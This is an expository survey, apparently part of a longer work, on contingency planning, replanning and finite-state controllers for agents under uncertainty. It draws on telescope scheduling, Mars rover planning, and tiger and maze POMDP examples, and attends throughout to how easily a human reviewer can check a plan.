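Suppose the planner adds a branch after each of the two unreliable steps, and these branches always repair the failure. The plan then fails only if one of the eight reliable steps fails, so its chance of success rises to $0.99^8 \approx 0.92$. A third branch, for one of the reliable steps, would add less than one percentage point. The ten steps can succeed or fail in $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, and a plan that covered them all could need a case for each. The two branches cover only four of these combinations, but those four have a total probability of about 92%.

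### Just-In-Case scheduling

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tried this on telescopes that run all night without staff. In *Just-In-Case Scheduling* (1994), Drummond, Bresina and Swanson describe how astronomers request observations, each with a window, typically one to eight hours long, in which it may start. A scheduler orders the requests and gives each a narrower start interval. If the telescope finishes one observation outside the start interval for the next, the schedule breaks and the telescope stops.

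Nobody can predict exactly when an observation will end, because the telescope has to search a patch of sky to centre each star. Swanson, Bresina and Drummond, in *Robust Telescope Scheduling*, also blame slack in the drive train and inaccurate software timing. These errors add up over the night. The scheduler could allow for the worst case at every step, but the telescope would then waste time waiting. The telescope could also compute a new schedule after each break, but it would stand idle while it did so. Just-In-Case scheduling does the extra computing before nightfall:

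1. Take a schedule from an ordinary scheduler, which ignores uncertainty.
2. Work out when each observation might finish. If it can start between $t_1$ and $t_2$ and lasts $\mu$ on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$, assume that it finishes between $t_1 + \mu - \sigma$ and $t_2 + \mu + \sigma$.
3. Estimate the chance that the schedule breaks at each observation. This is the chance of getting that far, multiplied by the share of the previous observation's finishing times that fall outside the interval for this one.
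4. Pick the observation with the highest chance of a break, and run the scheduler again for the case in which the telescope misses its interval.
5. Attach the new schedule as a branch, and repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

In an example from the paper, the first observation starts at time 9 and lasts 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so it finishes between 17 and 21. The second finishes between 25 and 37. If the third may start only between 25 and 34, this interval misses the last 3 of the 12 units of time in which the second might finish, so the estimated chance of a break is 25%. If that is the highest chance in the schedule, the algorithm keeps the third observation for finishing times up to 34 and adds a branch for later ones.

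Drummond and colleagues tested the algorithm on real requests, using durations measured at an observatory in Arizona. The original schedule had 116 observations. They ran it 1,000 times in a simulator and recorded how much of the night had passed when the schedule halted. They then let the algorithm add a branch, ran the simulator another 1,000 times, and repeated both steps for up to 30 branches.

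Without branches, the schedule had a 40% chance of breaking 14% of the way through the night and a 40% chance of running to the end. The first branch removed the early break, but the new schedule could itself break 25% of the way through. After ten branches, the telescope got through 96% of the night on average. The plan grew only linearly with the number of branches, since each adds at most one more schedule for the rest of the night. Each run of the scheduler took about a minute, so the algorithm could add about 50 branches in the hour before twilight.

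This is a strong result for one scheduling problem. According to the paper, it depends on the original schedule having room for improvement, a few breaks accounting for most of the risk, and the alternative schedules being no more fragile than the original. The ten-step plan meets the second condition because two steps cause most of its failures. If each of the ten steps failed 5.1% of the time instead, the plan would still succeed 59% of the time, but perfect branches at two steps would raise this only to 66%.

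The telescope's durations were also fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 2.5% of the average. When the researchers increased the standard deviation in the simulator, the schedules broke earlier, and adding branches made up for only part of the loss.

### Choosing branches by value

Some failures matter more than others. *Handling Contingency Selection Using Goal Values* (Onder and Pollack, 1997) describes a planner called Mahinur that multiplies the probability of each failure by the value of the goals that would be lost. In the paper's example, a robot has two goals for each part: painting it, worth 560, and processing it correctly by shipping it if sound or rejecting it if flawed, worth 100. Painting fails 5% of the time, and 30% of the parts are flawed. Mahinur's first plan paints and ships every part, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 100 = 30 from flawed parts and 0.05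 × 560 = 28 from failed painting. Mahinur therefore handles flawed parts first, by adding an inspection and a branch that rejects them. If painting were worth 700, its expected loss would be 35 and Mahinur would handle failed painting first, even though it happens far less often.

Mahinur assumes that all failures are equally hard to recover from. Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Contingency Planning*, drop this assumption in a method for Mars rovers. In their example, a rover has 20 units of energy and must perform two actions that each use between 5 and 15 units. The first action always succeeds, so the most likely failure is running out of energy during the second. But a branch there would be useless if every alternative also needs energy. The plan should branch after the first action, when the rover knows how much energy is left and can still use it.

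For each possible branch point, Dearden and colleagues calculate

$$\text{Gain} = \int_0^\infty P(r)\,\max\{0,\; V_b(r) - V_m(r)\}\,dr,$$

where $P(r)$ is the probability density of having $r$ units left, $V_m(r)$ is the value of carrying on with the main plan, and $V_b(r)$ is the value of the best alternative. The planner branches where the gain is largest.

To put numbers on the rover example, suppose that the goal is worth 100, that each action is equally likely to use any amount between 5 and 15 units, and that the rover could instead take a photograph that needs 5 units and is worth 30. With $r$ units left, the second action succeeds with probability $(r-5)/10$, so carrying on is worth $10(r-5)$. This is less than 30 when $r$ is below 8. The branch should therefore be "if fewer than 8 units are left, take the photograph". Its gain is

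$$\int_5^8 \tfrac{1}{10}\,\bigl(30 - 10(r-5)\bigr)\,dr = 4.5,$$

which raises the value of the plan from 50 to 54.5.

In a real problem, the planner can't calculate $V_b$ until it has planned the branch, and planning every possible branch would take too long. Dearden and colleagues estimate it by working backwards from each goal and adding up the energy needed to reach it. In one of their examples, a goal worth 5 needs 25 units at the start, while a goal worth 1 needs only 6. A rover that starts with between 6 and 25 units should therefore go for the goal worth 1.

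These estimates are rough because they treat every action as using exactly its average amount of energy and ignore conflicts between actions. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the estimates lead to the right branch.

### The best plan with at most k branch points

Adding the most valuable branch at each round doesn't always lead to the best plan of a given size. Meuleau and Smith (2003), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, find the best plan with at most $k$ branch points on each path by solving an enlarged POMDP. It contains $k+1$ copies of the original, one for each number of branch points the agent has left. The agent ignores its observations unless it takes an "observe and branch" action, which gives it one observation and moves it to the copy with one fewer branch point. In the last copy, it can only follow a conformant plan.

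They tested this on a milder tiger problem, in which the safe door gives a reward of 6 and the tiger costs 10. The table compares their values for a horizon of three steps with those for the original rewards of 10 and −100:

| Branch points allowed on each path | Milder tiger | Original tiger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | −3 |
| 2 | 1.855 | 2.72 |

With the milder tiger, the first branch point brings nearly all of the gain. With the original tiger, the first adds nothing and the second brings all of the gain, so a planner that added branches one at a time and kept only those that raised the value would never keep the first.

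Another of their tests uses a small maze in which each move takes the agent one or two squares, at random. At a branch point, the agent sees which sides of its square have walls, which gives eight possible observations. The best nine-step plan with one branch point makes three fixed moves, looks at the walls, and then follows one of four fixed lists of six moves. That plan contains 27 moves in total, while a complete policy tree with eight observations and nine steps could have 19,173,961 nodes.

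Meuleau and Smith report that their algorithm was much faster than trying every plan in the tiger and maze problems, but slower on an empty 10-by-10 grid. The agent can reach only a few squares of that grid in a short time, and the algorithm wastes computation on the others.

A limit of $k$ branch points can apply to each path or to the whole plan, and this makes a large difference to a reviewer. With eight possible observations, a plan with two branch points on every path can have nine branch points and 64 endings. A limit on the whole plan keeps it smaller, but the planner then has to decide how to share the remaining branch points among the branches. If the observation is a number, such as the energy left, the planner can also use only two branches per branch point, one for values up to a threshold and one for values above it.

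A simpler method would be to penalize the agent for each observation and increase the penalty until the plan has few enough branches. Meuleau and Smith explain why this can give the wrong branches. The agent incurs the penalty only when it reaches a branch point, so a high penalty favours branch points that it rarely reaches.

Limiting the number of branches can make a plan harder to find. Bonet studied how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists that is sure to reach the goal, with at most $k$ branch points on each path:

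| Problem | Any number of branch points | At most $k$ branch points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can observe the whole state | EXP | EXPSPACE |
| The agent can observe part of the state, and goals may refer to what it knows | 2-EXP | 2-EXPSPACE |
| The agent can observe the whole state, and the plan has polynomial length | PSPACE | level $2k+4$ of the polynomial hierarchy, or lower |

If the agent can observe the state after every action, the planner can work out the best action for each state separately. In a plan with limited branching, the agent acts blindly between branch points, so the planner has to track sets of states, as in conformant planning. Limiting the branches makes planning easier only when the plan is also short, but a reviewer still benefits from having fewer branches to read.

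### Wrong probabilities, shared causes and rare disasters

All these methods rely on the planner's probabilities. If one of the eight reliable steps in the ten-step plan actually fails 20% of the time, the plan with two branches succeeds 75% of the time instead of 92%. The telescope experiments do not test for this kind of error, because the simulator used the same averages and standard deviations as the algorithm. They do show that the algorithm can tolerate a crude formula, since it treated all finishing times in an interval as equally likely, while the simulator drew durations from a bell curve. The telescope repeats its observations for weeks, so its operators can update the figures every day, but a rover driving onto new ground has no record of earlier attempts there.

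Failures can also share a cause. Dust on a rover's solar panels may leave it with too little energy for either an action or the alternative meant to replace it. If each repair in the ten-step plan works only half the time, the two branches raise the chance of success to 75%, not 92%.

Methods that choose branches by probability alone can miss rare disasters. Suppose one failure happens 20% of the time and causes a loss of 100, while another happens 1% of the time and causes a loss of 10,000. Just-In-Case scheduling would cover the first, although the second has five times the expected loss. Mahinur's rule would cover the second, but only if the planner has a good estimate of its probability. A step that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding in all of 100 trials, so its record may contain no failures.

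Even a well-placed branch can be unusable if the plan has not prepared for it. Dearden and colleagues point out that a rover may have to warm up a backup system before switching to it. The plan then needs an extra action well before the branch, which their method does not yet add.

### Rover operations and the missing branch

When the telescope has no branch for what has happened, it makes a new schedule on the spot, which loses some observing time. A Mars rover is less able to do this. According to Dearden and colleagues, its computer is too slow for much planning, and operators must approve many risky actions in advance. Operators typically send commands only once a day, so they have to build the daily plan and check its safety well beforehand.

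The rover Sojourner, which landed in 1997, followed a fixed sequence of timed commands without branches. Its operators loaded backup sequences in advance only for drastic events, such as losing contact with Earth. Horstmann and Zilberstein (2003), in *Automated Generation of Understandable Contingency Plans*, call this method as safe as possible but inefficient, and report an estimate that plan failures kept the rover idle for 50% to 70% of the time. They add that NASA did not use policies computed from Markov decision processes because an error in the model could cause strange behaviour that would be hard to detect in a large policy table.

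In 2003, Meuleau and Smith gave three reasons for keeping rover plans small. Scientists and operators had to understand and change them, engineers had to simulate them in detail in a limited time, and the rover had little storage and a slow link to Earth. NASA also required that plans contain no loops.

Horstmann and Zilberstein show how short a good plan can be if loops are allowed. In their example, a rover is on a slope with seven positions, with a valuable target at the top and a lesser one at the bottom. A table of the best action for every position and time left is too long to understand easily, but an equivalent plan has only six nodes. The rover drives to the top and collects data until fewer than 128 seconds are left, drives to the bottom and collects data until fewer than 57 seconds are left, then drives to the middle and waits. Every condition compares one number with a threshold,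 so an operator can check them one by one.

A daily plan for a real rover has about a hundred actions, many with uncertain results. Dearden and colleagues conclude that a planner can prepare only for the important contingencies and must leave the rest to replanning during the run. The operators who approve such a plan therefore have not seen what the rover will do in situations that the plan's branches don't cover.

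## Replanning instead of writing every branch

An agent with enough computing power can leave the branches out and plan again whenever something unexpected happens. The simplest version needs only an ordinary planner, which takes a problem without uncertainty and returns a list of actions. The loop runs as follows:

1. Keep track of the belief state.
2. Make an assumption that removes the uncertainty, such as "the first road is open" or "every action has its most likely result".
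3. Have the ordinary planner find a list of actions that reaches the goal if the assumption is true.
4. Carry out the list one action at a time, and compare each observation with what the assumption predicts.
5. When an observation contradicts the assumption, update the belief state and go back to step 2. Stop when the goal holds in every state that is still possible.

In the road chain that Muise and colleagues used, snow blocks one road in each pair. With 20 pairs, the planner can start by assuming that the first road of every pair is open, which gives a list of 20 checks and 20 drives. Each time the agent finds a first road blocked, the planner returns a new list that starts with the other road. If the two roads in each pair are equally likely to be blocked, this happens ten times on average, so the planner runs about 11 times. The agent passes through 41 of the 4,194,301 nodes in the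 full tree, and the planner never works out most of the others.

The agent still has a policy, because running the planner on a given history produces the next action. But the complete policy exists only as the planner's behaviour, and it isn't succinct in the formal sense, since the planner may need exponential time. If the planner makes random choices or stops at a time limit, the same history can lead to different actions on different runs.

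### FF-Replan in the planning competition

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that applies this loop to worlds where the agent sees the state but can't be sure what its actions will do. The program won the first international probabilistic planning competition in 2004, although most other entrants used methods designed for Markov decision processes. Each planner had 30 attempts at each problem and 15 minutes in total, and a server simulated the results of its actions.

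The winning program kept only the most likely result of each action, so it failed when success was possible but unlikely. In one air travel problem, the agent has to repeat an action with a very small chance of success until it works. The program planned as if the action never worked, and it failed all 30 times. A later version turns every possible result into a separate action, so the planner can pick whichever result it needs. That version succeeded all 30 times.

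Yoon and colleagues didn't enter the 2006 competition, but they ran the later version on its problems afterwards. It had a higher success rate than the official winner in every family except packet scheduling. The table shows five of the nine families:

| Problem family | FF-Replan | Official winner |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | 100% | 27% |
| Randomly generated | 100% | 65% |
| Driving through traffic lights | 71% | 56% |
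| Blocks that may explode | 52% | 43% |
| Packet scheduling | 51% | 54% |

Its solutions could be roundabout. In a ball-catching family, its successful attempts took 588 actions on average, and the winner's took 20.

Yoon and colleagues attributed much of this success to the problems, most of which didn't test the full difficulty of planning with chance. In many of them, an agent whose action fails can just try again. But in one of the 2004 problems, the agent has to drive to a goal by one of two routes, only one of which has spare tyres, and a flat tyre without a spare ends the trip. FF-Replan reached the goal in 7 of 30 attempts, while another planner succeeded every time.

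### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, such as having a flat tyre and no spare. In *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, Little and Thiebaux (2007) worked out when a replanner does worse than a planner that takes probabilities into account. According to the summary in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), for a replanner to do worse, the problem must have several paths to the goal, and the choice between them must affect the agent's chances. It must also have a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing differently while either choice could still lead to the goal.

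Their example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall, after which replanning is no use. A planner that keeps only the most likely result of each action ignores the fall and climbs. A planner that can choose the result of each action also climbs, because that gives the shorter plan.

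One remedy is to give each result a cost of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability. The plan with the lowest total cost is then the single most likely path to the goal. Calling for help costs 0 and climbing costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, so the planner calls for help. But this method considers only one path at a time. Suppose a courier can take a road that reaches the destination 60% of the time, or a road that leads to one of three side streets, each with probability 30%, that all reach the destination. The second road succeeds 90% of the time, but its most likely path has a probability of only 30%, so the planner chooses the first.

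After this criticism, the competitions moved towards problems of this kind. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux's tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, which starts from the work of a Mars rover, lists dead ends, processing power, safety and lost opportunities as weaknesses of replanning. In *Probabilistic Replanning with Guarantees*, Schmalz writes that even state-of-the-art probabilistic replanners cannot guarantee reaching the goal, and proposes one that uses operations research techniques to provide guarantees.

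### Replanning when facts are hidden

When the agent can't see the whole state, the planner has to assume what the agent will observe. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, describe how CLG, a planner by Albore, Palacios and Geffner, does this. If an action needs a hidden fact to be true and the agent can check it first, CLG plans the check and then continues as if the check will show that the fact is true.

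*Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) makes the assumptions explicit. Suppose an agent is looking for an object that could be in any of several places, and the agent can see only the place where it is standing. The paper's K-Planner gives the ordinary planner an extra action, "assume that the object is here", which is available wherever the agent could check. The resulting plan might be "go to the first place, assume that the object is here, pick it up". The agent follows the plan up to the first assumption, looks, and replans from what it has learned.

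K-Planner also combines observations. In one test, the agent must find a monster, the wumpus, that gives off a stench in the neighbouring squares. The agent smells the stench in a square after visiting all but one of that square's neighbours, and concludes that the monster is in the remaining one.

Bonet and Geffner ran K-Planner on 545 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each, and it solved 462. In one solved problem, the agent has to find and deliver 18 balls of four possible colours on a 9-by-9 grid, which gives more than $10^{45}$ possible initial states. K-Planner did worst on ball problems, solving 26 of 75. One reason for such failures is that the program rereads the whole problem each time it plans.

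Brafman and Shani's own planner, SDR, picks one possible state at random and plans for the observations the agent would make if that state were the real one. This removes CLG's bias towards favorable observations. To keep the ordinary planner's problem small, SDR also considers only a few of the other possible states. Its plans can therefore contain actions that are impossible in a state it left out, so SDR checks each action before the agent takes it, working backwards through the history to find what must have been true at the start for the action to be possible. On most existing test problems, SDR found plans faster than CLG, and the plans were about as long or slightly longer.

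An optimistic assumption about a hidden fact can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a robot has to get downstairs by one of two ramps, which it can roll down but not climb. Each ramp ends at a door, and exactly one of the doors is open. The robot can see which one by first driving to a window, or by rolling down a ramp and looking at the door there.

The shortest plan is "roll down the left ramp, assume that the door is open, go through". A planner that prefers short plans will choose this one, or its mirror image, because looking through the window adds a step that the assumption makes unnecessary. If the left door is locked, the robot gets stuck at the bottom of the ramp. The contingent plan "look through the window, then take the ramp that leads to the open door" works whichever door is open. If the building has ten floors like this and each door is equally likely to be the open one, the replanning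 robot gets all the way down once in 1,024 attempts on average. The contingent plan always succeeds, and it is still one sentence long. No conformant plan would work, because a fixed list of actions has to specify one ramp in advance.

### When replanning is sure to reach the goal

Avoiding dead ends is not quite enough when facts are hidden. Suppose an agent has to leave a lamp on, but it can't see the lamp and its only action is to flip the switch. The goal is never more than one action away, yet the agent can never know whether the lamp is on. Brafman and Shani call this a belief dead end, a belief state from which the agent can't reach one where the goal is certain.

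They prove that replanning reaches the goal after a finite number of steps under the following conditions:

- each action has one result, and observations are always accurate;
- the ordinary planner always finds a plan if there is one;
- the agent keeps track of every possible state;
- in every belief state the agent can get into, whichever of its states is the real one, some series of actions leads to certainty that the goal holds.

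In the proof, a plan made for an assumed state succeeds if that state is the real one, or if the agent can't tell the two apart while following the plan. A failed plan therefore rules out at least the assumed state, so the agent never needs more plans than there are initial states, and often needs far fewer. The road chain with 20 pairs has 1,048,576 initial states, but each check rules out half of those that remain, so 21 plans are always enough. Brafman and Shani call the proof's assumptions "admittedly strong", and the proof doesn't cover the sampling that makes SDR fast.

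Bonet and Geffner set similar conditions for K-Planner. The agent must be able to get from any reachable state to any other. Hidden facts may determine whether an action is possible but not what it does, and the constraints that describe the initial uncertainty, such as "the object is in exactly one place", must stay true throughout. Each stretch of a plan then either reaches the goal or reveals a hidden fact, and known facts stay known, so the agent eventually reaches the goal. Bonet and Geffner add that planning under optimism "is not always good", in particular when the agent can't back up.

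The modeller can remove a dead end by restricting when an action is allowed. In Brafman and Shani's simplified version of the wumpus problem, the agent may enter a square only if it knows that the square is safe, so it can never die. With a similar rule, "never roll down a ramp unless you know that the door at the bottom is open", the robot would go to the window first. A reviewer can read a rule like this far more easily than a full plan, but somebody has to think of the dead end in advance.

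### Sampling possible futures

A planner can also try out many futures before each action, and Yoon and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In hindsight optimization, the planner randomly draws a complete series of chance events and finds the best plan given those events. It repeats this many times and takes the action that most often came first in those plans. In policy rollout, the planner simulates each possible next action, lets a simple policy choose the rest, and averages the results over many runs. They tested a rollout version of FF-Replan on the exploding blocks, where it improved on the original by a significant margin.

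The two methods behave differently on the tiger problem. In hindsight optimization, each sampled future includes the tiger's position, so the planner opens the safe door at once in every future. Half the votes go to each door and none to listening, because an agent that knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen. The real agent opens a door at random and loses 45 points on average.

In policy rollout, the simulated agent receives only observations. Take the simple policy "always listen", which earns −3 over three steps. The average total reward from each point on is:

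| Belief in the more likely side | Steps left | Listen, then keep listening | Open the better door, then keep listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | −3 | −47 |
| 0.85 | 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −1 | −45 |
| 0.97 | 1 | −1 | +6.7 |

The agent therefore listens twice and opens a door only if the sounds agree. This is the optimal three-step policy and has a value of 2.72, but the policy used in the simulations never opens a door. Larger POMDPs need a deeper search. The planner builds a tree of sampled actions and observations from the current belief state, then discards it after acting.

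Averages from samples can be wrong. With ten simulations of opening a door at a belief of 0.97, there is a 26% chance that the tiger is behind the opened door in at least one, and one such run lowers the average for opening to −1, the same as for listening. Because their samples can differ, two agents with the same program and the same history could act differently.

### Computing everything in advance

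Control engineers use the same loop and call it model predictive control. At each moment, the controller computes the best series of moves over the next few steps, makes the first move, measures the result and computes again. When this computation is too slow for a machine, engineers can use explicit model predictive control, which solves the problem beforehand for every possible measurement.

Suppose a cart at position $x$ should be at 0. In one step it can move by any amount $u$ between −1 and 1, and the cost is $(x+u)^2 + u^2$, which penalizes both distance from 0 and effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -x/2$. When $x$ is above 2 or below −2, that move would exceed the limits, so the cart moves by −1 or 1 respectively. The whole control law has three regions, with a formula for each.

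With 20 such carts, each can be in any of its three regions regardless of the others, so the table has $3^{20}$ = 3,486,784,401 regions. A reader can state the rule for one cart and apply it to all. If the carts share a power supply, the best move for one depends on the positions of the others, so the rule can no longer be stated one cart at a time. Looking further ahead also multiplies the possible regions, because each planned move can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. The online controller needs only the model, the cost function and a program that solves the problem for the current position.

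A replanner for hidden states can also write out its complete policy. It plans as far as the first observation, plans again from each possible answer, and continues until every branch reaches the goal. CLG has a version that does this, and Muise and colleagues measured its output on three ball problems of increasing size:

| Ball problem | Nodes in CLG's plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| cballs-4-1 | 343 | 0.2 seconds |
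| cballs-4-2 | 22,354 | 20 seconds |
| cballs-4-3 | 1,247,512 | 28 minutes |

Muise and colleagues' planner needed about three minutes for the third problem because it reuses earlier planning results, while CLG plans afresh for every new belief state. They argue that writing the full plan is worth the effort when there are dead ends, because a planner that examines every branch finds the bad ones before the agent takes them. In the ramp example, examining the branch in which the left door is locked would be enough for the planner to send the robot to the window.

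### What a reviewer has in hand

While a replanning agent runs, a reviewer can look at the next steps, the model, the goal and the planner. The next steps are usually short and easy to read, though experiments are needed to show how well people judge them. For the robot on the ramps, reading the next steps is not enough, because "Roll down the left ramp, go through the door" looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know that the plan assumes the door is open. K-Planner's lists include each assumption as a separate step, so a reviewer who received the full list could ask what happens if one of them is false.

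The planner can answer such questions one at a time. For example, the reviewer gives it a history in which the left door is locked, and it reports that no plan exists. Each run covers one history, so the reviewer still has to choose which histories to try. The planner uses the same model and goal for every history, so an error in either affects every later plan.

A person who approves the current list of actions has not approved the lists that will replace it. In Bonet and Geffner's tests, the number of lists varied widely. When the agent had to get past wumpuses, K-Planner made 2.4 plans on average for a run of 35 actions, so a person could have approved each one. In a family of problems where the agent has to find doors in walls, it made 85 plans for 133 actions. If operators had to approve every new plan over a link they used once a day, as with the early Mars rovers, that run would take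 nearly three months.

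## Finite-state controllers and short memories

A finite-state controller spares the agent from replanning and the reviewer from approving new plans, because it fixes every future action in advance without writing out a tree. It is a policy with a fixed number of memory states. The agent is always in one of these states, and the state is all that it keeps of its history. A controller consists of:

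- a finite set $N$ of memory states, one of which is the starting state;
- an action rule $\psi$, which gives an action $\psi(n)$ for each memory state $n$;
- a memory update $\eta$, which gives the next memory state $\eta(n,o)$ after observation $o$.

The agent takes the action for its current memory state, receives an observation, follows the matching link to the next memory state and repeats. It doesn't plan or update probabilities during the run. The policy consists of $|N|$ actions and $|N| \times |O|$ links, however long the agent runs.

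### A controller for the tiger problem

If the tiger problem goes on for ever, a good policy is to listen until one side leads by two sounds, open the other door, and start again. It needs five memory states:

| Memory state | Action | Next, after a sound on the left | Next, after a sound on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level (start) | listen | left leads by one | right leads by one |
| Left leads by one | listen | left leads by two | level |
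| Right leads by one | listen | level | right leads by two |
| Left leads by two | open the right door | level | level |
| Right leads by two | open the left door | level | level |

After a door opens, the next sound carries no information, so both links lead back to the start. A policy tree for the same behaviour has 1,048,575 nodes for 20 steps and about $10^{15}$ for 50 steps. No finite tree covers an infinite run.

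Kaelbling et al. built this controller from finite-horizon plans. They computed the best plans for longer and longer horizons, with later rewards discounted, and drew the choices for each step as a row of nodes linked to the row below. From 56 steps on, every row had the same structure, so they could replace the endless series of rows with a single row whose links lead back to itself. After they removed the nodes that an agent starting with no information never reaches, five remained.

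Other small problems have small controllers. Cassandra and colleagues use the row of four squares, with the goal on the third, in a version where moves never fail. Their controller has three memory states, which move the agent right, right and then left. An agent on the second square reaches the goal with the first move, one on the first square with the second move, and one on the fourth square with the third. In a 4-by-4 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, two memory states are enough, because the agent can alternate between moving down and right. Most of the problems they tried needed no more than 30 memory states. The largest problem, with 23 states and 11 observations, needed only four.

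### Exact evaluation

The agent's next memory state and the next state of the world depend only on the present pair of the two. The pairs therefore form a Markov chain, a random process without choices, with $|S| \times |N|$ states. If $\beta$ is the discount factor, the constant by which each step shrinks later rewards, the value of being in memory state $n$ while the world is in state $s$ is

$$V(n,s) = R(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \sum_{o} O(s',a,o)\, V(\eta(n,o),\, s'), \qquad a = \psi(n).$$

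Solving a system of linear equations, one for each pair of world state and memory state, gives the controller's exact value. With 1,000 world states and 100 memory states, there are 100,000 equations, which a computer can routinely solve.

The tiger controller has ten pairs, but it can be evaluated with three equations. An agent that starts with no information always has the same belief when it is in a given memory state, and left and right are symmetrical. Let $v_0$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the average values when the lead is zero, one and two:

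$$v_0 = -1 + \beta v_1, \qquad v_1 = -1 + \beta(0.745\,v_2 + 0.255\,v_0), \qquad v_2 = 6.68 + \beta v_0.$$

The chance that the second sound agrees with the first (0.745) and the average payoff of opening a door at a lead of two (6.68) are the same as in the three-step policy. With $\beta = 0.95$, the solution is $v_0 = 19.4$. With $\beta = 0.75$, it is 1.93, which matches the optimal value in solver output for this problem on RDocumentation, a website of software manuals. Waiting for a lead of two is optimal for every discount factor between 0 and 1, because waiting for a third sound always loses more reward than the extra certainty adds.

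The same Markov chain also gives the frequency of events, which the total reward does not show. The agent listens 2.68 times on average before it opens a door, so in 1,000 steps it opens about 271 doors. It chooses the wrong door 3% of the time, so it meets the tiger about eight times. A controller that waits for a lead of three meets the tiger about once in 1,000 steps, but its value at $\beta = 0.95$ is 16.3 instead of 19.4. A reviewer who thinks that eight encounters are too many can conclude, without reading any branches, that the model's penalty of 100 is too low.

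Exact evaluation relies on the model being correct. The next table shows what happens to the controller from above if the agent's hearing is worse than the designer assumed, and what the best controller would be in each case, with $\beta = 0.95$:

| Chance that a sound is correct | Value of waiting for a lead of two | Best lead | Memory states for the best lead | Value of the best lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
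| 85% | 19.4 | 2 | 5 | 19.4 |
| 75% | −20.0 | 3 | 7 | −0.5 |
| 65% | −75.3 | 6 | 13 | −13.8 |
| 55% | −145.4 | 14 | 29 | −19.8 |

At 65%, the original controller does much worse than an agent that always listens, which gets −20. The best lead can also depend on the discount factor. At 65%, it is five for $\beta = 0.75$, which is the lead Kaelbling et al. report for this reliability. They use the example to show that there is no known limit on how large the best controller can be for a problem of a given size. All four rows describe a world with two states, three actions and two observations, and they differ in only one probability.

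A designer who is unsure of the model can evaluate one controller in several models and use the lowest value as its score. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) do this for sets of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations. If the four reliabilities in the table defined such a set, the original controller's score would be −145.4.

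All of this assumes the model lists its states. If $n$ yes-or-no features describe the world instead, the chain has $2^n \times |N|$ states. Liberatore's result on short policies suggests that even a controller with five memory states can then be hard to evaluate.

### How planners find controllers

Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, improves a controller step by step:

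1. Start with any controller and solve the linear equations for its value.
2. Consider possible new memory states. Each consists of an action and, for every observation, a link to one of the present memory states. Keep those that are best for at least one belief.
3. If a new memory state has the same action and links as an old one, change nothing.
4. If it is at least as good as an old one in every state of the world, put it in the old one's place. Otherwise, add it to the controller.
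5. Remove old memory states that are no longer best for any belief, unless another memory state still leads to them.
6. Repeat until the improvement is smaller than a chosen margin.

Hansen illustrates the method with a marketing problem from Sondik's thesis. A company can sell a luxury or a standard version of its product. It can't see whether consumers prefer its brand, only whether they buy. The first round adds a memory state to the controller, for a total of three, the second changes all three, and the third yields no further improvement.

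Each round that changes the controller makes it at least as good for every belief and better for some. The method always comes within the chosen margin of the optimum after finitely many rounds. On ten test problems, it was between 10 and more than 120 times as fast as value iteration, which computes the best plans for one step, two steps and so on until their values settle. Some of the controllers had only a few memory states, and others had several hundred. A person could check a controller with a few memory states by hand, but one with several hundred memory states and ten observations would have thousands of links to check.

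Hansen's method still had to search the many possible new memory states in step 2, so it was feasible only up to about 10 or 15 states, actions or observations. It also placed no limit on the size of the controller. Poupart and Boutilier keep the number of memory states fixed and let the controller choose its actions and links at random, with probabilities that the planner adjusts. When no adjustment improves the controller, their method adds one or a few memory states and continues.

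Random choices can make up for missing memory. In the row of four squares, an agent that has no memory and sees only whether it is at the goal must use the same rule on the other three squares. If it always moves right, it never leaves the fourth square, and if it always moves left, it gets stuck on the first. If it moves right 72% of the time and left otherwise, it reaches the goal from anywhere, after 2.9 moves on average. The controller with three memory states needs two moves on average. However, a reviewer can predict only the statistics of the random controller, not what it will do in a single run.

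A planner can also decide on a size first and search for the best controller that fits. With five memory states, three actions and two observations, there are $3^5 \times 5^{10}$, or about 2.4 billion, ways to fill in the actions and links. With 11 memory states there are about $10^{28}$. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 1999) uses branch and bound to avoid trying them all. The program fills in the actions first and then the links, one at a time. For each partly filled controller, it computes the value an agent could reach if it saw the true state and could choose the missing entries afresh in every state. No completion of the controller can do better, so if this bound is below the value of a known controller, the program drops the partial controller and all its completions.

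The bound is loose when a problem is hard because of what the agent doesn't know. In the tiger problem, an agent that sees the tiger earns 10 at every step, for a total of 200 at $\beta = 0.95$, while the best controller that can't see it earns 19.4. Meuleau and colleagues also give a faster method, which starts from a random controller and gradually adjusts its probabilities to raise its value. This method can stop at a controller that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Both methods handle large worlds well but slow down quickly as the controller grows. They therefore suit problems with many states and few observations where some simple policy does well, which are also the problems where a reviewer has the best chance of reading the result.

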